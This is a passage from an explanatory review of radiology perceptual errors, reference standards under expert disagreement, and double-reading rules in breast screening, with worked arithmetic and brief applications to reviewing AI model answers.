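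Berbaum and colleagues don't know why the effect changed, but suggest that changes in training and practice may be responsible. The films and readers also differed, so the results from different decades aren't directly comparable. Some of the reluctance may be sensible. The native abnormalities in 2015 included extra ribs in the neck and calcium in the aorta, which a radiologist who has just found a possible cancer might reasonably leave out. But the set also included tuberculosis and a collapsed lung, which a radiologist couldn't reasonably leave out.

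### How large the effect is

In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect in computer-generated breast images. They inserted up to two lesions in each image, either masses or calcifications (specks of calcium). They also made two copies of each two-lesion image, removing a different lesion from each, so they could compare how often people found the same lesion in the same tissue with and without the other. Thirty-four people with experience of breast imaging and 42 undergraduates clicked on the lesions they saw. These participants found 52.2% of lesions that were alone in an image, but only 29.6% of second lesions after finding a first.

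The experienced readers found no more lesions than the students, which suggests that the task required little of a radiologist's knowledge. The masses were all one size and shape, and the calcifications were also identical to each other in size and shape, so the students could learn in a few practice trials what to look for.

The gap probably also overstates the effect. Suppose a reader has a 52% chance of finding any lesion, and finding one has no influence on finding another. Among 100 images with two lesions, this reader will find both in 27, only one in 50 and neither in 23. The reader makes a first find in 77 images and goes on to a second in 27 of them, or 35%. That is 17 points below 52%, although this reader doesn't suffer from satisfaction of search at all. In general, if the chance of finding each lesion is $p$, the expected rate for second lesions is

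$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + 2p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The drop appears because when a reader finds only one of two lesions, the missed one always counts as the second. Matching the images removes this bias only if the image fully determines whether a given reader finds the lesion. If chance also affects this, some of the bias remains, and the true effect in the mammogram study could be from about 6 to 23 points. The chest-film experiments don't have this problem, because they counted responses to the native abnormality whether readers found it first or second.

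The estimated size of the effect depends on how it is calculated. In their review, Adamo and colleagues applied four published methods to the same results from a letter-search experiment and got standardized effects (the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people) from 0.93 to 1.63. The method that corrects for the bias just described gave 0.95. So the effect is real and large in that task, but some earlier papers probably exaggerated it. For radiologists reading digital chest films, the best estimate is the 2015 figure of about seven percentage points fewer abnormalities reported, with no measurable loss in the ability to tell abnormal from normal.

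Readers' expectations also affect what they miss. In *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2023), untrained participants searched for happy and angry faces laid faintly over cluttered photographs of natural scenes. They missed more of the faint faces when the same picture contained a conspicuous one. This effect was larger for participants who rarely saw pictures with two faces than for those who often did.

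### Stopping early, looking for more of the same, or running short of attention

In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten readers and found that they spent the same total time on films with no lesion, one or two. If the readers had stopped once they found something, they should have spent less time on films that contained an abnormality. A typical reading took 46 seconds, and on average the readers found the added nodule at 18 seconds and the native abnormality at 25. The radiologists in the 2015 experiment also read no faster when the nodule was present.

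Equal total search times could hide a small loss of time spent on the rest of the film, because dealing with the nodule takes time. But *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), which tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists, reports that they looked at the region around the native abnormality for about as long with the nodule as without it. In contrast, a 1995 eye-tracking experiment found shorter searches on films with two abnormalities, but it set a limit of 30 seconds per film, and the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of the readings.

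The evidence for early stopping is stronger in laboratory studies of students. Students who search for less time after finding one target miss more second targets, and those who expect a second target search for longer. This fits the result with the faces. Early stopping may help explain why some people miss more than others, but it can't explain why radiologists fail to report abnormalities they have looked at. In the 1995 experiment, they had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

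Perhaps readers keep looking for more of whatever they have just found. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of target, people missed more second items when these differed from the first in color or type. They still missed some when the two items were identical, so this tendency can't explain every miss. In the virtual mammograms, the students found 37% of second lesions of the same kind as the first but only 19% of the other kind. The experienced readers found 29% and 30%, respectively. They found a second lesion faster if it was of the same kind, so the first find did seem to influence their search a little, but it did not affect which kind they missed.

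The remaining explanation is that keeping the first find in mind uses up attention and memory that the reader needs to find the second. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people missed the second target less often when researchers removed the first as soon as it was found. In another version, researchers ended the search at the first find and later showed the same display without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had been the only one from the start.

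Attention also dips for about 200 to 500 milliseconds after a person spots something, which makes them miss some second targets. But readers of the chest films found the nodule and the native abnormality about seven seconds apart on average, so such a short dip can't explain many of the misses. A load on memory could last longer, and it would fit the evidence that readers look at the abnormality without recognizing it.

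Berbaum, Franken and colleagues found some support for failed recognition in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*. They had 20 readers describe aloud what they were attending to, to distinguish abnormalities the readers considered and rejected from those they failed to notice. Fewer of the misses were rejections than gaze times alone would have suggested. Talking also reduced satisfaction of search, perhaps because it made the readers more deliberate.

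Shortage of attention has the strongest experimental support of the three explanations, but most of that support comes from experiments in which students searched for letters. Adamo and colleagues note that, as of 2021, nobody had explicitly tested this explanation in radiology. They propose a combined theory in which the first abnormality found stays in memory as a template for what to look for next, and describe it as largely untested. None of these accounts easily explains the 2015 result, in which radiologists took just as long and distinguished normal from abnormal just as well, but reported less.

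### Looking for one thing and missing another

Radiologists searching for one kind of abnormality can fail to notice something else that is visible but unexpected. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration in radiologists, in which Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 of them to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not notice it, and more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

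*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists looking for one kind of abnormality would miss another that mattered clinically. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules on a series of CT scans, the last of which came from a patient with a breast mass 9.1 centimeters across and swollen lymph nodes. When questioned afterward, 66% had not noticed the mass and 30% had not noticed the nodes. Neither years of experience nor a specialty in chest imaging made a detectable difference. The researchers then gave 30 other radiologists the same scan and a list of possible findings to check off. Only one missed the mass, and three missed the nodes.

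The second group had an easier job because the list mentioned a breast mass, so the contrast combines the benefits of a broader task and a hint. Hults and colleagues also doubt that the first group's misses were strictly inattentional blindness. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that radiologists train to look for incidental findings, so a tumor outside the lungs is not wholly unexpected, unlike a gorilla.

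Another experiment in the review by Hults and colleagues suggests that a mild change of emphasis does less harm. Radiologists read abdominal CT scans after learning that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but found about as many abnormalities in the other organ. Marking every nodule is a much more absorbing task and may leave less attention for anything else.

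### Rare abnormalities and tired readers

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and in laboratory experiments this happens even when they can look for as long as they like. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether it happens in breast screening. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

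A stricter threshold in the clinic, which would be a natural response to rare disease, doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The false positive rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If the radiologists had only tightened their thresholds enough to produce that drop, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, but they missed 30%. These figures are imprecise because there were so few cases, and the difference in false positives could be due to chance.

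The laboratory evidence on radiology more clearly suggests that prevalence changes readers' thresholds. Evans and colleagues cite work by Gur and colleagues in which changing the prevalence left the area under the ROC curve unchanged but shifted readers' confidence ratings. The clinical data don't clearly show the fall in false positives that usually accompanies a threshold shift, and they suggest a loss of accuracy that did not appear in Gur's experiment. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) did not see the prevalence effect in the laboratory when people searched mammograms for a range of targets with computer prompts.

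The hospital and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, a false alarm brings a woman back for more tests, and a colleague may interrupt the reading. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists would, if anything, be more motivated with real patients. That may be true, but it doesn't account for interruptions or the consequences of false alarms. A test that changed only prevalence would be very hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer, and nobody could ask them to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory.

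*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue, fast reading, distraction and interruption as risk factors for perceptual errors. In the 1991 timing experiment, stopping readers to record what they had found lowered their accuracy, which is some direct evidence on interruption. The effect of fatigue is difficult to separate from that of low prevalence in screening, because a reader who is tired from a long list has also just seen many normal films in a row. Students with poorer sustained attention do miss more second targets, which makes an effect of fatigue plausible, although that finding compares different people rather than the same reader when fresh and when tired.

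### Checking a long answer from a model

Someone who checks a long answer from a VLM is also searching for an unknown number of errors. Finding one may make the reviewer less likely to find or report the others, though this is an inference from images to text. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) tested doctors on text in *Don't blink*, inserting either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who* into one of four radiology reports. But with only one planted item, the experiment could not show whether finding one error makes a reader more likely to miss another.

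The effect might be weaker in text, because a reviewer who reads in order will reach every sentence. But this may not help much, since radiologists usually looked at the abnormalities they missed. Stopping at the first serious error does harm if the reviewer corrects it and approves the rest, but not if they reject the whole answer.

*The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016) reports that the obvious remedy, a checklist, showed no benefit in an earlier trial with radiologists. This may have been because the readers had to look away from the image to use it. The laboratory results suggest correcting the first error and then rereading the corrected answer from the beginning, preferably after a break. This approach still needs to be tested on text.

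Better models may also make reviewers less attentive to the errors that remain. If reviewers behaved like the mammographers, they would miss 12% of the errors from a model that got half its answers wrong, and 30% of the errors from a model that got one in 100 wrong. The better model would still be much safer, with about 0.3 missed errors per 100 answers compared with 6, but a reviewer's catch rate on the worse model would be a poor guide to their catch rate on the better one.

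## How a correct answer is set when experts disagree

To count the errors a reviewer catches, researchers must first decide which answers were errors. When radiologists disagree about a case, that decision depends on why they disagree. Researchers who build test sets have several ways to set the correct answer, and the choice can change a model's score a great deal.

### Three kinds of contested case

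Some disagreements end as soon as one reader points out what the others missed. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest films. When one radiologist marked a rib fracture, the other two generally accepted it once they looked again. The disagreements that remain after a second look are of three kinds.

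In the first kind, another test or the passage of time will settle the answer. On one film in the study by Duggan and colleagues, some readers saw a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) at the top of the left lung and others did not. After discussion, one panel decided that it was there and the other that it wasn't. A CT scan that day would almost certainly have shown which panel was right.

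In the second kind, the image lacks the information. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, compared 1,707 chest films with CT scans of the same patients. They classed 44.6% of the 3,573 abnormalities on CT as not visible on the film, including 588 of 783 lung nodules. These figures depend partly on definition, because they counted every nodule under 6 millimeters as invisible. If two radiologists disagree about whether such a film shows a nodule, the best answer is that nobody can tell from the film. A CT scan may still settle what the patient has, so this kind overlaps with the first. The film may also contain information that people can't see. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that detects inflammation around the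 roots of teeth, cite work in which measurements of image texture picked out diseased areas that readers couldn't see on the X-ray.

The third kind is a dispute over a category boundary. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), and grade 1 means doubtful. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two trainees graded 50 knee films and placed 23 at grade 1. Two readers can see the same tiny spur of bone and disagree about whether it counts as arthritis, and a better scan won't settle that.

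Experts can sometimes resolve a disagreement by agreeing on a definition. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes. Some had been counting fatty deposits over a wider area of the central retina than the protocol specified. Once they noticed, they regraded the affected images by a single rule.

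### Biopsy, scans and follow-up

An independent test is usually the best reference standard, but the patients who get one are not a random sample, because doctors biopsy what looks suspicious. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes the usual compromise, in which pathology confirms the cancers and two years of normal follow-up replace a biopsy for everyone else. A woman with a slow-growing cancer that nobody notices in those two years counts as healthy.

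The resulting distortion, called verification bias, can be large. The earlier reader of 1,000 chest films found 80 of 100 effusions and raised 90 false alarms. If every patient with a positive reading gets a CT scan but only one in ten of the others does, the scanned patients will include all 80 correct positive calls but only 2 of the 20 misses, so the reader's sensitivity will appear to be 98% instead of 80%. They will also include all 90 false alarms but only 81 of the 810 correct negative calls, so specificity will appear to be 47% instead of 90%.

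If the researchers choose the one in ten at random, they can repair this by counting each of those patients ten times. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* shows how much a few cases can then change the estimate. The software looked for blood clots in the lungs on 5,042 CT scans and flagged 93. Radiologists reviewed those and a random 107 of the other 4,949. To get figures for the whole collection, the researchers assumed that the software was right about every unreviewed negative scan. But each missed clot among the 107 would represent about 46 in the collection. Even if the radiologists found none among the 107, the collection could plausibly contain up to about 140.

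Using CT scans to set the correct answer introduces other biases. Patients who have both a chest film and a CT scan tend to be sicker than those who have only the film. Labels given to the film by someone who has seen the CT may also be biased by hindsight, as Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues acknowledge of their own labels. The scan can be wrong too. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study of teeth from human cadavers in which a dental CT scan showed 89% of the disease that pathologists confirmed under the microscope, and a single digital X-ray showed 27%.

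### Votes, discussions and old reports

For most images no such test exists, so researchers rely on readers' judgments. The most common method is a majority vote of three, which corrects occasional slips but often misses findings that are hard to see. If each reader has a 40% chance of spotting a subtle fracture, independently of the others, a majority will spot it only 35% of the time, while at least one reader will spot it 78% of the time. Counting a finding as present if any reader reports it therefore catches more of these fractures, but it also produces more false alarms. If three readers each independently raise a false alarm on 10% of normal films, at least one of them will do so on 27%.

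Duggan and colleagues compared these rules by checking how well the two panels agreed under each. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader positive | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
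| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

No single rule is best for every finding. Duggan and colleagues suggest accepting any positive reading for fractures, where the difficulty is spotting them, and using discussion with clear thresholds for edema and heart size. For nodules and types of opacity, they think a majority vote may be enough, though another kind of scan may be necessary. This advice is sensible but rests only on agreement between the panels, since there were no CT scans to check against.

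Discussion lets readers give reasons. In one case, two of three readers had called a heart normal until the third measured it and convinced them otherwise. But a senior or forceful member can also persuade the others. To guard against this, Duggan and colleagues had readers exchange typed comments anonymously, and 88% of disagreements ended within two rounds. Even so, the second panel ended up calling noticeably more films positive than the first did for every finding except fractures. The knee panel in Baltay and colleagues' study met to talk, and sometimes gave different final grades to films with identical sets of initial ratings.

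Researchers call this kind of structured discussion adjudication, but they also use the word when one further reader, often a senior one, decides the disputed cases alone, much like arbitration in a clinic. That is cheaper, but it applies one person's threshold to the very cases where readers' thresholds differ.

Whichever method they use, researchers should publish how often the readers disagreed before agreeing on an answer. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, a test of ChatGPT-5 on dental X-rays, calls this measurement "not applicable" because the standard was a consensus. But the three experts first read every image independently, so the researchers could have calculated how often they disagreed.

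The easiest source of labels is the reports that radiologists have already written. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* describes using language models and text-matching rules to extract labels from them. The extraction can introduce errors, but omissions in the reports are a larger problem. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* notes that radiologists mostly mention what matters for the patient's immediate care and tend to skip borderline findings. If a program labels unmentioned findings as absent, a model will be marked wrong for reporting something that the radiologist saw but didn't write down.

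*Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a review of 16 studies, found five that used the clinical report alone as the reference standard. In another, the AI's own output helped set the standard, which almost guarantees a good score.

### How much the choice changes a score

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs*, tested one commercial program on films from 5,887 people at health checks who had also had a CT scan. With CT as the standard, 618 people had an abnormality that needed attention, and the area under the program's ROC curve was 0.77. Three radiologists looked at the films of those 618. When the researchers counted only the 405 abnormalities that at least one radiologist could see on the film, the area rose to 0.84. A stricter rule that left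 only the 227 clearest cases raised it to 0.87.

The program's output was the same throughout. A hospital that wants to know how many sick people the program will miss should use the first figure. The others are better for comparing the program with a radiologist who has only the film, since no radiologist saw anything on a third of the films where CT showed an abnormality.

Dental AI shows a larger difference, but the comparison is less controlled. One commercial product family found 92.3% of diseased teeth in a study where two people reading the same X-rays set the standard, and 47.9% in a study where specialists reading CT scans set it. Alkhattab and Bokhary, who report both figures, warn that the studies also differed in size, patients and design. Of the 44 dental studies in their review, 34 used a reading of the same image as the standard or didn't make clear what standard they used.

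The standard can also affect whether AI seems to help people. Baltay and colleagues had 51 high-school students judge the 50 knee films with and without a deliberately imperfect model. When the students' answers were scored against the labels from the films' public collection, the model raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. On the 27 films the new panel considered clear, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that, in the main analysis, could easily be due to chance.

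Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 doubtful films. On these, seeing the model's answer led students to switch to the collection's label 116 times and away from it 26 times. The model was trained on other labels from the same collection, so students were probably learning the collection's cutoff from its answers. The new panel's labels were also a weak authority, because its members agreed little before discussion (kappa 0.18 across the five grades). The experiment shows that the result depends on the standard used, but it doesn't show which standard is better.

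### Scoring against a reader who makes mistakes

A little arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time, while the reader who supplies the reference answers is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%). The model therefore appears to be 86% accurate. In general, for a model with accuracy $m$ and a reader with accuracy $r$,

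$$\text{apparent accuracy} = mr + (1-m)(1-r)$$

As with kappa, a model that copies the reader gets a perfect accuracy score, even though here it is right only 90% of the time. Ranking the two models by score would therefore put the worse one first.

Noise in the reference also makes improvements look smaller. A model that improves from 90% to 95% appears to improve only from 82% to 86%. Krause and colleagues saw a similar effect when changes to their eye-disease model raised its area under the ROC curve for moderate or worse disease from 0.942 to 0.986, measured against the verdicts specialists reached after discussion. The gain was smaller when measured against the specialists' majority vote, which had missed 11.9% of the cases they agreed on after discussion.

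Running the formula backward recovers a model's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy only if the model's errors are independent of the reader's, which they rarely are. The 95% model appears 95% accurate if all its mistakes are on images that the reader also gets wrong, and 85% accurate if none are. Someone who has only the scores cannot tell which is the case.

Alkhattab and Bokhary work out the sensitivity of a model that knows about disease only through readers' labels:

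$$\text{true sensitivity} = S_M S_R + (1 - C_M)(1 - S_R)$$

Here $S_M$ and $C_M$ are the model's sensitivity and specificity against the labels, and $S_R$ is the readers' sensitivity to disease. The first term covers disease that both the readers and the model found, and the second covers disease that the readers missed but the model flagged by chance. If the model has a reported sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and readers find 27% of the disease, as in the cadaver study, the model would find about 26%. This is presented as a scenario, since a real model may find some of what the readers missed.

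### Estimating the truth and the readers together

A majority vote gives a careful reader and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight readers by reliability without knowing any of the correct answers.

1. Start by treating the majority's answer on each image as correct.
2. Use those provisional answers to estimate how common the finding is, and each reader's sensitivity and specificity.
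3. Use the estimates to recalculate the probability that each image shows the finding. Start from the odds implied by its prevalence. For each reader who answered "yes", multiply by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For each who answered "no", multiply by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.
4. Put these probabilities in place of the provisional answers, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

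In an invented example, three readers judge 1,000 films, half of which show the finding. Whether or not the finding is present, Anna is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent. All three agree on 470 films. Anna disagrees with both of the others on 110, and Ben and Carl each do so on 210.

The majority vote is right on 889 films. Anna agrees with it on 890 and the other two readers on 790 each, so the first estimates of accuracy are 89%, 79% and 79%. If Anna alone answers "yes", the odds that she is right are (0.89 / 0.11) × (0.21 / 0.79)² = 0.57, or a probability of 36%. The majority's answer is still chosen, but by a smaller margin than before. The probability rises to 46% after the next round of estimates and to just over 50% after another, then settles at 78%, which is how often Anna is right when she stands alone. The estimates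 of accuracy settle at the true values of 95%, 70% and 70%, and the final answers are right on 950 films.

This result depends on the readers making errors independently. Suppose instead that Carl trained under Ben and always gives the same answer. Ben and Carl now win every vote, so the algorithm starts by rating them 100% accurate and Anna, who agrees with them on 680 films, 68%. Readers rated 100% accurate can't be outvoted, so repeating the steps changes nothing. The final answers are right on 700 films, and Anna has the lowest rating even though she is the best reader.

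Real readers don't copy each other so completely, but they share training and look at the same misleading shadows. Krause and colleagues found that dust on a camera lens repeatedly caused disputes because it looked like disease. Models share errors too. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, combined language models in groups of three to answer 200 text-based radiology questions. On about 6% of the questions, all three chose the same wrong answer, an error that no method can catch if it works only from the votes.

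Researchers use the algorithm to set reference standards. *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model* reports using it to decide which chest films showed an enlarged heart. Its output is a reasonable summary of what a panel thinks, particularly when some members are much better than others, but it's not a substitute for a test on the patient.

### Keeping the spread of opinions

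All these methods produce one answer per image. The alternative is to record the disagreement in the label. If six of ten radiologists call a heart enlarged, the label is 60%.

Suppose six of ten radiologists say that a heart is enlarged and four say it isn't. One model gives a 60% probability that it is enlarged, and another gives 99%. The second model has the lower squared error against the majority's "yes" (0.0001, compared with 0.16), but the first has the lower average error against all ten radiologists' answers (0.24, compared with 0.39). Scoring against the majority label therefore favors a model that is more certain than the experts are as a group. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of ethical questions, notes that radiologists and the doctors who refer patients to them are often comfortable with "probably normal", while AI developers tend to force such judgments into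 fixed categories.

Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimates how often a model would agree with the next qualified reader instead of setting a single correct answer. On 1,144 selected points on breast-cancer slides, a model agreed with five pathologists about 55% of the time, but estimates for a future pathologist ranged from roughly 41% to 65%, depending on the statistical assumptions. Estimating this agreement is more honest than inventing a consensus, but five readers are too few to do it very precisely.

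One objection to using the split among readers as the label is that a clinic needs a single decision, since a surgeon either inserts a chest drain or doesn't. The share of readers who see a pneumothorax is also not the probability that the patient has one, so a model that learned to reproduce the split would have learned only how radiologists read the image.

The second point is right for cases that a test can settle, where the label should be the test result. It is much weaker at a category boundary, where the split among readers is most of the available information. A hospital that needs a decision can keep the spread in its test set and apply a threshold later, for example acting on one opinion in three for a fracture and requiring a majority for something less urgent. If it records only a "yes", it can't later recover the fact that six of ten readers voted for it. In practice the spread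 is crude, because most panels have three members and can produce only four values.

### Leaving out the uncertain cases

Many researchers avoid the problem by testing only on images where the answer is clear. The test sets in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* included only mammograms that two radiologists agreed on. Excluding unclear images makes scoring less ambiguous, but it also raises the scores. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, leaving out 10 of 127 breast cancers as "non-visible" raised a program's area under the ROC curve from 0.897 to 0.930.

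The report checker in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* was right 98.5% of the time on reports that two automatic labelers labeled the same way. On a separate set that also allowed reports they disagreed on, it was right 93.4% of the time, so its error rate was more than four times as high. Some of the extra errors may come from wrong reference labels, but an overseer would want to know about the drop either way.

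Leaving cases out can also change the mix of those that remain. In the public collection, half of the 50 knee films were labeled normal and half arthritic. Once Baltay and colleagues removed the 23 doubtful ones, 21 of the remaining 27 showed arthritis. The model's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 77.8%, but answering "arthritis" every time would also have scored 77.8%.

The most important information lost when a test leaves out ambiguous cases is how a model behaves when it should be unsure. If the test includes no grade 1 knees, a VLM that would write "definite early arthritis" on one gets the same score as a VLM that would write "doubtful". Yet these are the patients for whom the wording is most likely to affect what the doctor does.

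Baltay and colleagues also scored the doubtful films first as all normal and then as all arthritic. The model's benefit to the students was not statistically significant under either assumption. But the scoring changed which kinds of mistakes students were counted as making when they trusted the model. Every such mistake was a missed case of arthritis when the doubtful films were left out or counted as arthritic, but about 70% were false alarms when those films were counted as normal.

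## Double reading and how two opinions are combined

A clinic has to make a decision about every image, including the doubtful ones that a test set can leave out. In 1947 the team that compared tuberculosis films recommended that at least two people read each survey film independently. This remedy, called double reading, needs a rule for combining the two answers. Most of the evidence on double reading comes from breast screening, where readers decide only whether the clinic should recall the woman for more tests.

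### Rules for settling a disagreement

The second reader can read blind or see the first reader's answer. If the two agree, their decision usually stands. If only one of them would recall the woman, the result depends on the rule for combining their opinions.

| Rule | What happens when only one reader would recall the woman |
|---|---|
| Either reader suffices | The clinic recalls her |
| Both must agree | The clinic doesn't recall her |
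| Consensus | The two readers discuss the case and decide together |
| True arbitration | A third reader looks at the point in dispute and decides |
| Pseudo-arbitration | A third reader reads the images without knowing about the dispute, and the majority wins |

Geijer and Geijer (2018) distinguish true arbitration from pseudo-arbitration in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*. A true arbiter can concentrate on the disputed spot, but knows that one colleague found it suspicious and another didn't. In pseudo-arbitration, the third reader gives an independent opinion but may overlook the spot.

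Clinics mix these rules. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes five British screening services. Three arbitrated only disagreements, and two arbitrated all recalls. Only one of the five kept its readers blind to each other's answers. In Norway, two radiologists score each breast from 1 to 5, and a score above 1 from either sends the case to a consensus discussion.

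A clinic can also save work by having the second reader look at only some of the images. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* notes that rereading only the normal screens tends to raise the recall rate, and rereading only the abnormal ones tends to lower it. If the readers don't know each other's opinions, rereading only the normal screens gives the same results as the "either suffices" rule, and rereading only the abnormal ones gives the same results as "both must agree". An overseer who checks only the positive findings in a VLM's draft is therefore applying the "both must agree" rule.

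### The arithmetic of two readers

Suppose two readers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent. Both miss the same cancer 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so "either suffices" has a sensitivity of 96%. Its specificity is only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, because a healthy woman avoids recall only if both readers pass her. Under "both must agree", sensitivity falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Specificity rises to 99.75%, because both readers raise a false alarm about the same healthy woman only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

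Real readers' errors overlap more than that. If each reader misses a share $q$ of cancers and the correlation between their misses is $r$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap, which is zero when misses are independent ($r = 0$) and largest when the readers miss exactly the same cancers ($r = 1$). With $q = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, both readers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of cancers, so "either suffices" has a sensitivity of 88%, instead of the 96% it would have if misses were independent. The same formula works for false alarms.

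| Rule | Sensitivity / specificity, independent errors | Sensitivity / specificity, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% / 95% | 80% / 95% |
| Either suffices | 96% / 90.25% | 88% / 92.6% |
| Both must agree | 64% / 99.75% | 72% / 97.4% |

If two readers each have sensitivity $q$ and their detections have correlation $r$, counting a case as positive when either reader flags it raises sensitivity by $(1-r)\,q(1-q)$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the gain that independent readers would give. A second reader who misses everything the first one misses adds no sensitivity, however high $q$ is.

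Part of the remaining gain comes from recalling more women, which a single reader could also do to find more cancers. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, one reader who lowered the threshold for recall until specificity fell to 92.6% would reach a sensitivity of about 85%. At a correlation of 0.5, the sensitivity of two readers is therefore only about three percentage points higher than that of one more cautious reader.

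Figures in Geijer and Geijer's review allow an estimate of the correlation between two readers' errors. In a study of breast MRI, double reading raised sensitivity from 80% to 91% and lowered specificity from 88% to 81%. If a scan counted as positive when either reader was suspicious, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 for both misses and false alarms. Three studies of lung nodules on CT imply correlations of 0.35 to 0.48 for misses. These are rough estimates from small studies, but they suggest that 0.5 is only a little pessimistic.

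Arbitration can improve both sensitivity and specificity. If a third reader is as good as the first two and all errors are independent, a majority vote has a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 99.3%. If errors are correlated, the benefit depends on how well the third reader handles the disputed cases. At a correlation of 0.5, two readers looking at 100 cancers both find 72, disagree about 16 and both miss 12. A single reader finds 80, the 72 plus half of the disputed cancers. To do better than one reader on both measures, the arbiter therefore has to recall more than half of the disputed cancers and dismiss more than half of the disputed false alarms. Deciding the disputed cases at random would be no more accurate than using a single reader and would take more than twice the work.

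### What happens in breast screening

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows the effect of recalling a woman if either radiologist recommends it, based on 99,013 Dutch screening examinations. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second recalled another 612, 82 of whom had cancer. The second radiologist's additional recalls therefore included about 6.5 false alarms for each cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first radiologist's recalls.

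Arbitration removes many of the false alarms. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women at 33 English centers. The first reader would have recalled 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers would have recalled 6.19%. After arbitration the centers recalled 4.08%, fewer than the first reader alone would have. They found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged. The comparison somewhat favors double reading, because cancers that the first reader flagged and arbitration dismissed can't be counted, though a single reader would have found them.

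*Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, a meta-analysis that included 17 comparisons of double with single reading, supports the English result. Double reading in general increased both detection and recalls, but double reading with arbitration raised the odds of detecting a cancer by 2% to 15% and lowered the odds of recall by 4% to 8% (95% confidence intervals).

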